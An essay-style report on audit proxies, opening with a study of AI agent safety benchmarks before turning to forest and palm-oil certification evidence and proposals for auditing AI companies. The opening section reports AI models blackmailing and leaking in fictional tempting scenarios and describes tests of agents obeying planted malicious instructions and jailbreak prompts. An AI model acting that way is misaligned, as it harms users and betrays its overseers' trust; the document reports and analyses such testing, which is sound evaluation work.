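AI researchers can test proxies more easily than food inspectors can, because they can run the same models through many tests. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did this with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 of these completed three main benchmarks:

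- R-Judge asks a model to read records of what other agents did and identify the unsafe ones.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests how much of a harmful task an agent will complete when a user asks.

The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22. (Wang and colleagues used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models, so the earlier formula is only approximate here.) At that level, a model in the top half on one benchmark has about a 57% chance of being in the top half on another. Four of the models show how much the scores can differ. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

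| Model | Recognising harmless records as harmless (R-Judge) | Resisting planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Llama-3.1-8B came first of the 18 on AgentHarm, last on recognising harmless records and second to last on resisting planted instructions. It is a small model, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of its high score may reflect limited ability.

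Tests of closely related behaviour agreed much better. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with someone who wants to do harm. An auditor could reasonably use one as a rough proxy for the other. However, with 19 models from eight developers, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97.

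The study also shows that a small sample of models can suggest a link that isn't there. Across seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless records and the AgentHarm score was −0.64, which suggested that developers had to trade one for the other, but across 18 models it was 0.02. Random error might also hide real links, because the researchers ran each model on each benchmark only once.

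A good safety score may mainly show that a model is capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability and training compute, which would let companies present ordinary progress as progress on safety. If capability improved every kind of safety, auditors could infer something about the rest from a narrow test because the results would share a cause, but more recent results mostly suggest otherwise.

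Wang and colleagues compared the models' results on two general knowledge exams with their other behaviour. Models with better exam results tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they also tended to blackmail and leak more in fictional scenarios that tempted them to (a correlation of −0.44 between exam results and avoiding this behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers increased the number of models to 40, so more capable models may not be worse at resisting these temptations, though there is no sign in these figures that they are better.

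*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about applying human rights to people's lives, GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of 15 models. It scored more than a point above Kimi-K2.6 on capability, but barely above it on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

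A strong correlation across models and languages may not help an auditor find one model's weaknesses. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general ability in a language correlated with cultural sensitivity (0.84) and with fewer successful attempts to make the model misbehave (−0.47). Most of this came from differences between the models' averages and between the languages' averages. When the researchers removed those averages, the correlations shrank to 0.23 and −0.03. A company that wanted to know in which languages its own model was unusually easy to attack would therefore learn almost nothing from the ability scores.

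These results suggest that auditors can use one test of harmful compliance in place of similar tests, but should not take a good score as evidence that a model will resist planted instructions or avoid blackmail. A general exam can't replace tests for those two problems. The correlations may differ for newer models, and nobody has shown that they would hold if a law rewarded companies for one of the scores.

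### When a narrow check exposes wider faults

A narrow check works best as a proxy when the easiest way to improve the number also removes the other faults. When American pulp mills changed their bleaching process, a regulator who measured chloroform only in the air would also have learned something about the water. In Milwaukee, chlorine killed the bacteria that inspectors looked for in the water but not the parasite, so the absence of bacteria did not show that the parasite was gone too. A hiring tool's impact ratio is a better proxy if the vendor has to clean up its records to raise it than if the vendor can simply add women to the bottom of a list.

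The measured and unmeasured properties must also be strongly correlated among the firms or systems that the auditor is checking now. A correlation found in older data may no longer hold, because firms change their behaviour once they know which measure they are judged on. The agent benchmarks showed that seven systems are too few to establish the correlation.

The check has to be hard enough for some systems to do badly, unlike the Primus food audits, which nearly every plant passed.

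Finally, a bad result reveals wider problems only if someone finds out what caused it. An investigator might have traced the low impact ratios in New York's published hiring audits to bad records or a useless test of skill, but the law did not require an investigation.

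## Do broader audits do better? The record of forest certification

Broader audits can protect things that a narrow audit would miss, but they don't guarantee progress on every criterion. Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification is a good test because its auditors examine how a logging business treats trees, wildlife, workers, neighbours and the law. In Gabon and the Republic of Congo, cameras recorded large mammals about three times as often in FSC-certified forests as in nearby uncertified forests. In Mexico, economists detected no effect of FSC certification on deforestation.

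Most of the research compares certified forests with uncertified ones, not with forests under a narrower audit. It is therefore better evidence of what a broad audit can achieve than of whether a narrower one would have achieved less.

### Ten principles and a yearly visit

Conservation groups started FSC in 1993, a year after governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. According to *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015), FSC has ten principles for managing a forest, which include obeying the law, protecting workers, respecting Indigenous peoples' rights, protecting the environment and monitoring the results. Dozens of criteria spell these out, and more than two dozen countries have added indicators suited to local conditions. For example, the principle on Indigenous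 rights might lead to a criterion that communities must consent to logging on their land, and then to an indicator that the company has a signed agreement.

Independent certification bodies, rather than FSC itself, certify forests, and they need accreditation to show that they follow FSC's rules. Their auditors inspect a forest before certifying it and return every year while the five-year certificate lasts.

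Auditors cannot inspect a whole forest. The certified forests in the Mexican study averaged about 19,000 hectares, and the areas that companies log in Gabon and the Republic of Congo often exceed 200,000. Auditors therefore visit a sample of sites and rely on documents and interviews for the rest.

When a forest fails to meet a criterion, the auditor issues a corrective action request, which states what the manager has to change. The forest can get or keep its certificate while the manager corrects a minor failure, such as an out-of-date map. The manager has to correct a major failure, one serious enough to defeat the purpose of a criterion, before the forest can get a certificate. A manager who corrects failures too slowly can lose the certificate.

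### What auditors asked Mexican forests to fix

The requests are a useful record of what a broad audit finds. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2017), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, analysed 1,162 requests that auditors sent to 35 certified forests in Mexico, or about 33 per forest. Most concerned minor procedural issues. Requests about social, economic and legal issues outnumbered those that required environmental changes on the ground.

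The breadth of the audit may have distracted auditors from the trees, but in a 2014 working paper on the same requests, Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage propose two other explanations. The first is that FSC attracted forests whose managers were already doing well, so auditors had few serious environmental faults to find. The second is that forests owned by whole communities, as most of Mexico's are, are difficult to govern. A community may log carefully but keep poor records of who agreed to what.

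Managers usually complied quickly, and they received fewer requests over time. The decline could mean that the forests were improving or that auditors were becoming more lenient. Counting requests also gives a request to update a map the same weight as a request to stop logging beside a stream.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter reviewed earlier research and found mixed evidence from other countries. In Bolivia, Nebel and colleagues found mostly minor faults that were easy to correct. Newsom and Hewitt found that most requests in 129 certified forests across 21 countries required substantial changes on the ground. The Rainforest Alliance published this second study about its own certification programme, so it had an interest in the result.

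### No visible effect on Mexican deforestation

Corrective action requests show only what auditors asked for. To find out what happened to the trees, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter used satellite images of 3,010 Mexican forests from 2001 to 2012, 64 of which FSC had certified at some point.

Early efforts to promote FSC in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed, and certified forests tended to be larger and farther from cities. Loggers and farmers might have left many of those trees standing even without certification, so a simple comparison with uncertified forests would be misleading. The researchers instead matched each certified forest with similar uncertified forests in the same region, for a sample of 205. They also compared each forest with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between forests, such as a careful manager, would not distort the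 result.

They found no statistically significant effect. Estimated deforestation was slightly higher under certification, by 18% to 33% of the usual rate, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The same economists' published article, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), also found no detectable effect.

This doesn't prove that certification had no effect. Forests usually lost only about 0.11% of their area a year, and the main estimate for the matched sample was an increase in that rate of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about -0.03 to 0.09 percentage points, so certification might have reduced deforestation by a quarter or raised it by four-fifths. The satellite data also measured only the clearing of trees. If certification led loggers to do less damage to the remaining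 forest, the study would have missed that benefit.

One pattern in the data resembles the gaming of fixed audit dates. Certification's estimated effect on deforestation was close to zero in most years, but it jumped in the fourth year after certification and fell sharply in the fifth, just before the certificate came up for renewal. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter think this may be a sign that managers cleared trees early to avoid doing so near the audit. The pattern was not statistically significant, so it is only a reason to look again with more data.

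Mexico also offers some evidence on whether audits crowd out other scrutiny. Its environment ministry and forest agency encouraged certification because they lacked the money and staff to regulate forests properly, so the shortage of inspectors came before the audits and helped to cause them. At least 100 forests had obtained certificates since 1996, but only 48 had active ones by the time of the working paper. A regulator that relied on FSC would have had to find another way to monitor the rest.

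### Indonesia: fewer trees lost, more holes in the forest

If an audit covers many properties, researchers should measure more than one result. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) did this for Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*. Using data from 2000, 2006 and 2008, they compared 67 villages whose land overlapped FSC-certified logging areas to similar villages in uncertified logging areas. Most of the certificates dated from about 2006.

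| Outcome | Estimated effect of certification |
|---|---|
| Forest cover | About 5 percentage points higher |
| Villages reporting air pollution | 31 percentage points lower |
| Villages with acute respiratory infections | 32 percentage points lower |
| Villages relying mainly on firewood | 33 percentage points lower |
| Forest fires | No clear effect |
| Villages reporting water pollution | No clear effect |
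| Undisturbed forest interior | No clear effect |
| Forest along the edges of gaps | About 4 square kilometres more |

The last result probably comes from selective logging, in which a company cuts particular trees and leaves the rest. This saves forest overall but opens gaps in the canopy. An auditor who measured only total forest cover would have recorded the benefit and missed the gaps. FSC's broad criteria didn't prevent the gaps, because the scheme accepts selective logging.

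The improvement in forest cover is uncertain. It passes only a lenient statistical test that would wrongly find an effect about 10% of the time when there was none. All the certified villages were in areas run by four companies, so one unusually good or bad company could affect many villages at once.

The published formula also doesn't adjust for the different lengths of the two periods it compares. For each village, Miteva and colleagues took the forest lost in the six years from 2000 to 2006 and subtracted the forest lost in the two years from 2006 to 2008. A larger difference is supposed to show that deforestation slowed after certification. Suppose an uncertified village loses 1 percentage point of its forest every year. The formula gives 6 − 2 = 4. If a certified village loses 2.25 points every year, the formula gives 13.5 − 4.5 = 9. The certified village appears to do 5 points better,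 although it lost forest more than twice as fast and its rate of loss didn't change after certification.

The raw data suggest that forest cover recovered faster in the certified areas after 2006, so this flaw may not explain the whole result. But the study is weaker evidence of reduced deforestation than its headline figure suggests.

The health and air pollution results also need caution because they came from village leaders' answers to a government census. But these answers at least covered effects on people, which satellite images of trees cannot show.

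Indonesia's positive result was unusual at the time. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter found six studies that had tried to account for better-managed forests being more likely to seek certification, and the other five reported little or no environmental benefit. In Peru and Cameroon, researchers found no reduction in deforestation. In Honduras, certified loggers used gentler methods, yet fewer young trees grew back on their plots. Studies that did not adjust for which forests chose to join were generally more favourable to certification.

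### What the cameras recorded in Africa

Deforestation is easy to see from space, which may be why researchers study it so often. But a forest can lose its animals even if its trees remain, for example when hunters use logging roads to reach places that were once too remote.

Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024), in *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, studied this less visible harm in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They paired seven certified logging areas with seven nearby uncertified ones with similar terrain. They set up 474 automatic cameras, usually for two to three months, and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

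The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified forests. The difference came from the larger animals, which hunters prefer and which recover more slowly from hunting:

| Body weight | Encounter rate in certified forests, relative to uncertified ones |
|---|---|
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times as high |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times as high |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times as high |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |

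Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often in the certified forests. The teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps there. These findings fit the measures certified companies take, such as closing old logging roads, banning the transport of wild meat, supplying workers with other meat and employing rangers.

The result was consistent. Mammals over 10 kg were more common on the certified side in all seven pairs. If certification made no difference and each pair were equally likely to favour either side, this would happen by chance only once in 2⁷ = 128 times. (The seven certified areas belonged to only five companies, so the pairs are not fully independent and the true odds are less impressive.)

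The study's main weakness is that it has no photographs from before certification. The companies that sought an FSC certificate may already have controlled hunting better than their neighbours, which would look the same in the photographs as an effect of the audit. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter allowed for such lasting differences in Mexico by following each forest over several years. One certified company in the region also refused to let the researchers in, and its forests might have been worse than those of the companies that agreed.

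Animals may also behave differently where people hunt them, which would affect how often they pass a camera. Zwerts and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the results were so consistent for large species.

I think the African study is the best evidence for broad criteria, even though it lacks a baseline. An auditor who checked only for deforestation would have had no reason to ask about rangers or wild meat. That auditor could have given the same result to two logging areas with identical tree cover, even though elephants were much more common in one.

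### Chile and the forests that were at risk

A broad audit can achieve little in a forest that nobody was going to clear. Chile is a useful contrast with Mexico because companies there had been replacing natural forest with tree plantations. Heilmayr and Lambin (2016), in *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, studied three private schemes that tried to protect natural forest: FSC certification, the industry-led certification scheme CERTFOR, and a moratorium on clear-cutting.

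Together the schemes saved nearly 4,000 hectares of natural forest, according to Mongabay's *Market-based conservation programs slow deforestation in Chile, study finds* (2016). They fell far short of their aim of stopping deforestation completely, but Heilmayr considered the result a notable improvement on what would have happened without them. The study also found that private schemes could change what owners did on properties with high deforestation, whereas many government conservation programmes had protected land that was unlikely to be cleared.

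The moratorium concerned one property, while FSC covered ten principles. If the moratorium alone could save trees, the case for a broad audit as a way to do so would be weaker, but that result would not show how workers or Indigenous communities fared. *The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* looked at these wider effects and found that both FSC and CERTFOR encouraged companies to obey the law, and that FSC also led to improvements beyond what the law required. However, neither had resolved long-standing conflicts over Indigenous land claims and workers' rights.

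Both subjects are among FSC's ten principles. An auditor can check whether a company has a procedure for hearing complaints, but cannot settle a dispute about who owned the land generations ago. Including a property in the criteria ensures that somebody looks at it, but solving the problem is much harder.

### Palm oil: long criteria with a gap in them

Palm oil certification shows that an audit with broad criteria can still omit the requirement buyers care about most. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) sets environmental and social standards for growers, and about 20% of the world's palm oil production was certified in 2017. Many companies had promised to buy only sustainable palm oil and relied on the certificate to show they were doing so.

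*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) used satellite data from 2001 to 2015 to compare certified and uncertified plantations across about 188,000 square kilometres. Certification reduced deforestation overall but had no detectable effect on fires or on the loss of forest growing on peat, a wet soil that stores large amounts of carbon. Most plantations that joined were older and had little forest left, so even a large percentage reduction in deforestation saved only a small area.

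The criteria explain some of this. RSPO had forbidden growers to clear land of "high conservation value" since 2005, but it did not adopt strong rules against deforestation in general until late 2018, after the study had ended. A grower could therefore cut down some forest and still pass an honest audit. Kimberly Carlson told Mongabay, in *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017), that the standard was not enough to meet a promise of zero deforestation. A buyer who thought it was enough made the same kind of error as someone who takes a good impact ratio as proof that a hiring tool is fair.

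Carlson and colleagues recommended regular monitoring of clearly defined forest loss and stricter rules against using any peatland. These changes would make some criteria more exact without adding much to the list.

Some of the damage also moved elsewhere. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (2026) reviews the research on RSPO and reports that growers' reductions in deforestation were offset by clearing on land outside the area that Indonesia officially classes as state forest. Broad criteria cannot prevent this kind of displacement if they apply only to certain plantations. The same displacement occurred under a much narrower rule when American factories cut air pollution in regulated counties and increased it elsewhere.

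The 2026 study also examined a simpler approach, in which palm oil companies promised to stop deforestation in their supply chains. Compliance was high, but the promises produced no additional reduction in deforestation. A company can keep such a promise without preventing any deforestation if its suppliers had no plans to clear forest. A narrow commitment can have the same problem as FSC in Mexico, where the forests that joined tended to be the ones with least to change.

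### Certified companies facing charges

In March 2023, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *Deforestation Inc.*, an investigation of companies that sold timber and other forest products as sustainable. Reporters from 28 countries spent nine months on it and examined inspection records, data on environmental violations and court documents. They identified 48 auditing firms that had approved the practices of companies facing charges such as logging in protected reserves or on Indigenous land, using false permits and importing illegal timber.

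According to ICIJ's *About Deforestation Inc. investigation*, auditors ignored or failed to recognise obvious environmental damage by more than 340 of their clients, including timber traders, paper producers and furniture makers as well as loggers.

The cases go back to 1998, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies held certificates over that period. Some of the companies charged may not have been convicted. A certificate may also not cover the activity involved in the alleged offence. FSC, for example, issues separate certificates for managing a forest and for tracking certified wood through factories and shops. A furniture maker with the second kind might keep good records of its certified wood while importing illegal timber for another product.

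Even so, narrow scope is a poor explanation for many of these failures. FSC's own principles cover illegal logging and violations of Indigenous rights, so an auditor working to those principles would have had to look for them. More likely, the auditor visited too few sites, the company hid the evidence, or the auditor did not want to lose a client. Auditors in Gujarat likewise had a list of eight pollutants to check, but still reported dishonestly while the factories chose and paid them.

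### The price of a longer list

A broad audit costs more than a narrow one, or it examines each property less thoroughly. Suppose an auditor can afford 60 site visits and has time to check one property at each. If a fault exists at a share *q* of the sites, and the auditor always recognises it, the chance of finding it in *n* randomly chosen visits is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the sites have the fault and the auditor checks 60 sites for it, the chance of finding at least one faulty site is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. If the auditor divides the 60 visits equally among ten properties, only six sites are checked for the fault, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

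The narrow audit looks far better until one remembers that somebody has to choose the property in advance. Let *p* be the probability that the fault lies in the property the law selects. The narrow audit finds the fault with probability 0.954*p*, while the broad audit finds it with probability 0.265 wherever it is. The narrow audit is better only if

*p* > 0.265 / 0.954 ≈ 28%.

If all ten properties are equally likely to have the fault, *p* is 10%, and the narrow audit will find the fault less than 10% of the time. Legislators therefore need good reason to suspect one property in particular, though they don't need to be certain. The threshold also depends on how common the fault is:

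| Share of sites with the fault | Narrow audit of the right property | Broad audit of ten properties | Narrow is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 6% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 26% | 28% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 74% | 74% |

Narrow audits are best suited to rare faults, because the auditor needs many visits to have much chance of finding one. A few visits are enough to find a common fault, and the rest would be more useful for checking for other faults.

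There are also choices between one property and ten. Suppose legislators think there is a 25% chance that the fault lies in the likeliest property, 20% in the next and 15% in the third. An audit of only the first would find it 24% of the time. An audit of all ten would find it 26% of the time. If the auditor gave 20 visits to each of the top three, the chance would be 0.60 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 38%. (This treats every fault as equally harmful. If one would do much more damage than the others, it deserves more of the visits.)

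The calculation so far often overstates the cost of breadth because it assumes that the auditor checks only one property per visit. In a remote forest, travel may account for most of the cost. Suppose travelling to a site costs nine times as much as checking one property. The budget for 60 narrow visits would then pay for 31 visits at which the auditor checks all ten properties. The chance of finding a fault present at 5% of sites would be 1 − 0.95³¹ ≈ 80%, whichever property it concerned. The narrow audit would be better only if legislators were at least 83% sure that they had picked the right property.

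Some extra checks on AI would be similarly cheap. An auditor who has the retail chain's hiring records to compare men with women could also use them to compare older and younger applicants, if the records include ages. Testing whether the interview recordings are secure would take a different specialist and a separate budget, but one test might be enough because a security flaw in the vendor's software would affect all forty stores. If only one store manager in the chain ignores every woman on the list, however, finding that manager could take dozens of visits.

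## How can a mandate keep a narrow test and still watch the rest?

A law can keep one precise test and add cheaper ways of noticing other faults. Good evidence supports two kinds of addition. Random assignment, fixed pay and repeat measurements together made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more honest. American factories released less toxic waste where states made them plan how to control it. The case for the other additions rests mainly on arithmetic or accounting practice, and most of them are still proposals for AI.

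### Saying what nobody checked

The easiest addition is to have the audit report list what the auditor did not examine. The retail chain's auditor would write that the audit did not check whether the hiring tool picks good workers or whether the vendor stores the interview recordings securely. Readers would be less likely to treat a good impact ratio as approval of the whole tool.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report on a frontier AI company to list each exclusion and the reason for it. The reason matters because an exclusion is more worrying if the vendor refused to let anyone test its security than if the auditor ran out of time. By contrast, auditors on California's register will have to disclose only gaps within the scope they agreed with the client.

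No auditor can list everything outside the scope, so a law would have to supply a standard list of properties for the auditor to mark as examined or not. For frontier companies, the list could begin with the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction.

A report should also state how sure the auditor is. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as that a company complied with a rule in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise. Readers can easily read too much into the second wording. If two of the retail chain's forty stores have a fault, an auditor who visits one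 store at random has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and could then truthfully report that nothing came to their attention.

Legislators could require reasonable assurance about the impact ratio and limited assurance about security and accuracy. This would cost less than a thorough examination of all three.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI companies, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

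| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months on one system, tested mostly from outside | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Several months or more, with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
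| 3. High | Several years, with access to every model and process | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of that year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

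Each step up this scale makes the audit both broader and more reliable. The scale therefore has no level for an audit that answers one question with near certainty and ignores everything else, so a report would still need its separate statement of scope.

The main objection to scope statements is that readers ignore them. At Jensen Farms, nobody seems to have followed up on the audit's front-page note about the melons' wash water. Auditors may also come to use scope statements mainly as disclaimers against lawsuits. A law might as well require them because they take so little work to write, but they don't get the unchecked properties examined.

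### Drawing extra properties at random

A law could keep a fixed core test, such as the impact ratio, and have the regulator draw one or more other properties at random each year for the auditor to check. Whether this works better than checking everything lightly depends on how much it costs to start checking a property.

Take the earlier example of an auditor with 60 site visits, ten properties to watch, and a fault in one of them that affects 5% of sites. (The core test has its own budget.) As before, checking each property at six sites finds the fault about 26.5% of the time. If the regulator draws one property and the auditor spends all 60 visits on it, the chance is only

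0.1 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) ≈ 9.5%.

Rotation does badly here because each repeat visit for the same property adds less to the chance of finding a fault. The first visit adds 5 percentage points, but the sixtieth adds only about 0.2.

The result changes if each property takes a lot of work to set up. Testing the vendor's security, for example, requires hiring a specialist, arranging access and writing the test. Suppose the setup for each property uses up five of the 60 visits. Preparing all ten properties would then use up 50 visits and leave one for each property, so the chance of finding the fault would fall to 5%. If the auditor prepared only one property, drawn at random, 55 visits would remain and the chance would be 9.4%.

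The regulator could also draw several properties. If it draws *k* of them and each costs *c* visits to set up, the chance is

(*k*/10) × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), where *n* = (60 − *c*·*k*)/*k*.

| Properties drawn | No set-up cost | Set-up cost of five visits each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 15.1% |
| 10 (all of them) | 26.5% | 5.0% |

Drawing a single property beats checking all ten only when setting up the check for each property takes more work than about four visits. When set-up takes as much work as five visits, drawing three or four properties is better than either. The retail chain's auditor should therefore compare older and younger applicants every year, because the records already exist, and draw only from the properties that need a new specialist. Tests of whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon probably take a lot of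 set-up work too.

Some set-up costs occur only once. If auditors can reuse a security test every year, checking every property becomes cheaper after the first year, and rotation loses much of its advantage. A regulator could also spread the cost across firms by drawing the same properties for all of them, which would make their results comparable.

Choosing the property at random can also keep the vendor from neglecting the one that a single fixed test would leave out. In the model of the vendor whose two kinds of work compete, auditing only the impact ratio reduced effort on security from 0.67 to 0.33. If the auditor instead tosses a coin to decide which property to check, each carries half the expected reward, and the vendor's effort on each becomes (1 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.83, higher than before the audit. A fixed core test would weaken this effect because the vendor would know that the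 core always counts.

The vendor must not learn the result of the draw until the work is done. Otherwise it could maintain security in the year of the security audit and neglect it the next, much as some American counties seem to have cut air pollution on the days when monitors ran.

A bad run of draws can also leave a property unexamined for years. If the regulator draws one of the ten properties each year, security has a 59% chance of not being drawn in five years. Removing each property after its turn would guarantee a check within ten years, but firms could then predict the last few draws. These figures are based on every property being equally likely to have the fault, so a regulator should try the scheme on a small scale first.

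### Assigning auditors and repeating their measurements

A draw is useless if the auditor invents the results. The reform in Gujarat addressed this problem with backchecks, which New York could copy fairly cheaply. A second auditor could recalculate a fifth of the published impact ratios from the original hiring records, without a site visit.

In a backcheck, the second auditor could also test something outside the mandated audit, such as the security of a few vendors' recordings. Vendors would have little reason to game this extra test as long as no penalty depended on it. If security got worse at vendors with a mandated audit but not at similar vendors without one, the regulator would have evidence of displacement. Nobody has yet collected such evidence for AI.

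Assignment is harder among frontier AI companies because there are so few of them. Accounting rules typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and equally for each, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work. Many of the experts also own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

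Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, partly by having another auditor repeat some audits with the same access. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. They want the industry to stop relying on payment by the audited company before the practice becomes entrenched, though they don't recommend random assignment. Given China's experience with its air monitors, the overseer should also check whether the auditor has other contracts with the client.

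### Reporting what the auditor happens to see

An auditor calculating the retail chain's impact ratio might discover that anyone with the right link can watch the applicants' interviews. If the mandate covers only bias, the auditor may be free to say nothing. Requiring auditors to report serious problems they notice outside the scope would add little work, since they would not have to search for them.

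Accountants already have a similar duty. A 1995 American law requires an accountant who audits a listed company to tell its management about signs of an illegal act, even if the act may not affect the accounts. If the act would seriously affect the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it, either the company or the accountant must inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If AI auditors had to report only illegal acts, they wouldn't have to report a tool that is merely bad at picking workers.

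How much an auditor notices depends on what the audit involves. The auditor who walked through the Peanut Corporation of America's plant saw mould. An auditor who only receives a spreadsheet of selection rates will see very little, and many New York audits require nothing more. Who gets the report also matters, because a firm may ignore a warning that no one else sees.

If the client chooses the auditor, a duty to report faults may lead the auditor to look at less. The auditor could be punished for keeping quiet about a fault and could lose the client by reporting it, so they have good reason to rely on the data the client supplies and avoid seeing anything else. The duty would probably work better with assigned auditors.

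Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to be free to widen an investigation when new problems appear. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Companies could fairly object that the cost would have no limit. A law could cap it by reserving perhaps a tenth of the audit budget for questions the auditor chooses.

### Letting incidents widen the audit

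Incidents and major changes can also determine where auditors look. In addition to regular audits, Brundage and colleagues propose extra reviews after serious incidents and after major changes, such as a new model. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically once the facts it depends on have changed. These measures would help with faults that appear between audits and faults that nobody thought to check for.

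An incident makes a concentrated search more worthwhile. When checking a property required no set-up, spending all 60 visits on one property was better only if there was at least a 28% chance that the fault was there. Legislators writing a law in advance will rarely be that confident about one property out of ten, but almost anyone would be after interview recordings from two stores had appeared online.

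The trigger for a broader audit depends on reports of problems. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) point to the American aviation regulator's anonymous system for reporting dangerous or impaired pilots, and to a private group that already collects reports of AI incidents. They suggest that governments move towards a mandatory central system. Illinois will require frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, so its legislators could require a broader audit after such a report.

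Incident triggers cost almost nothing in quiet years, but they prompt an audit only after someone has been harmed. Many harms are never reported, as New York's reliance on complaints about hiring tools showed, so these triggers are better suited to crashes and data leaks than to bias. If every report brings an expensive audit, companies will also be tempted to define an incident as narrowly as they can.

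### Auditing how a firm looks for its own faults

All of these designs rely on outsiders to anticipate what might go wrong. A law can instead require the firm to do this and the auditor to check that the firm has done it properly. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this management-based regulation. The regulator makes a factory identify its own hazards, write procedures to control them and check that the procedures work, instead of setting a limit or prescribing a particular filter.

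Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when firms differ too much for one rule to suit them all and the regulator cannot easily measure the result. Food safety is an example. Two juice makers may use different fruit, machines and buildings, and laboratory results can arrive after perishable food has left the plant. A plant's operators usually know best where contamination could get in.

Coglianese and Crum think AI fits this description even better, because its uses are so varied and change so quickly. A fixed rule, such as a ban on using race as an input to a model, may not prevent discrimination, because the model can use postcodes instead. Coglianese and Crum would make firms document what a system is for and how it could fail, try to break it before release, and monitor it afterwards. An outside reviewer could then question the firm's plan. They suggest that such a reviewer might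 have asked for more testing in the dark before a self-driving car killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona in 2018.

According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), nearly all early Western AI regulation, mandatory or voluntary, took this management-based form. The Illinois audit of a developer's own safety plan is a later example.

The best evidence for the approach comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied about 31,000 plants across the country and found that toxic releases fell more at plants under these laws than at other plants. The plants under these laws were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. The comparison with other plants is important. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87% fall in toxic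 emissions, but Coglianese and Lazer note that many neighbouring states without comparable laws also did better than the national average.

The evidence from food safety is more mixed. After American meat and poultry plants had to write hazard plans in the late 1990s, *Salmonella* contamination fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. But limits on *Salmonella* took effect at about the same time, so the plans may not account for the whole drop.

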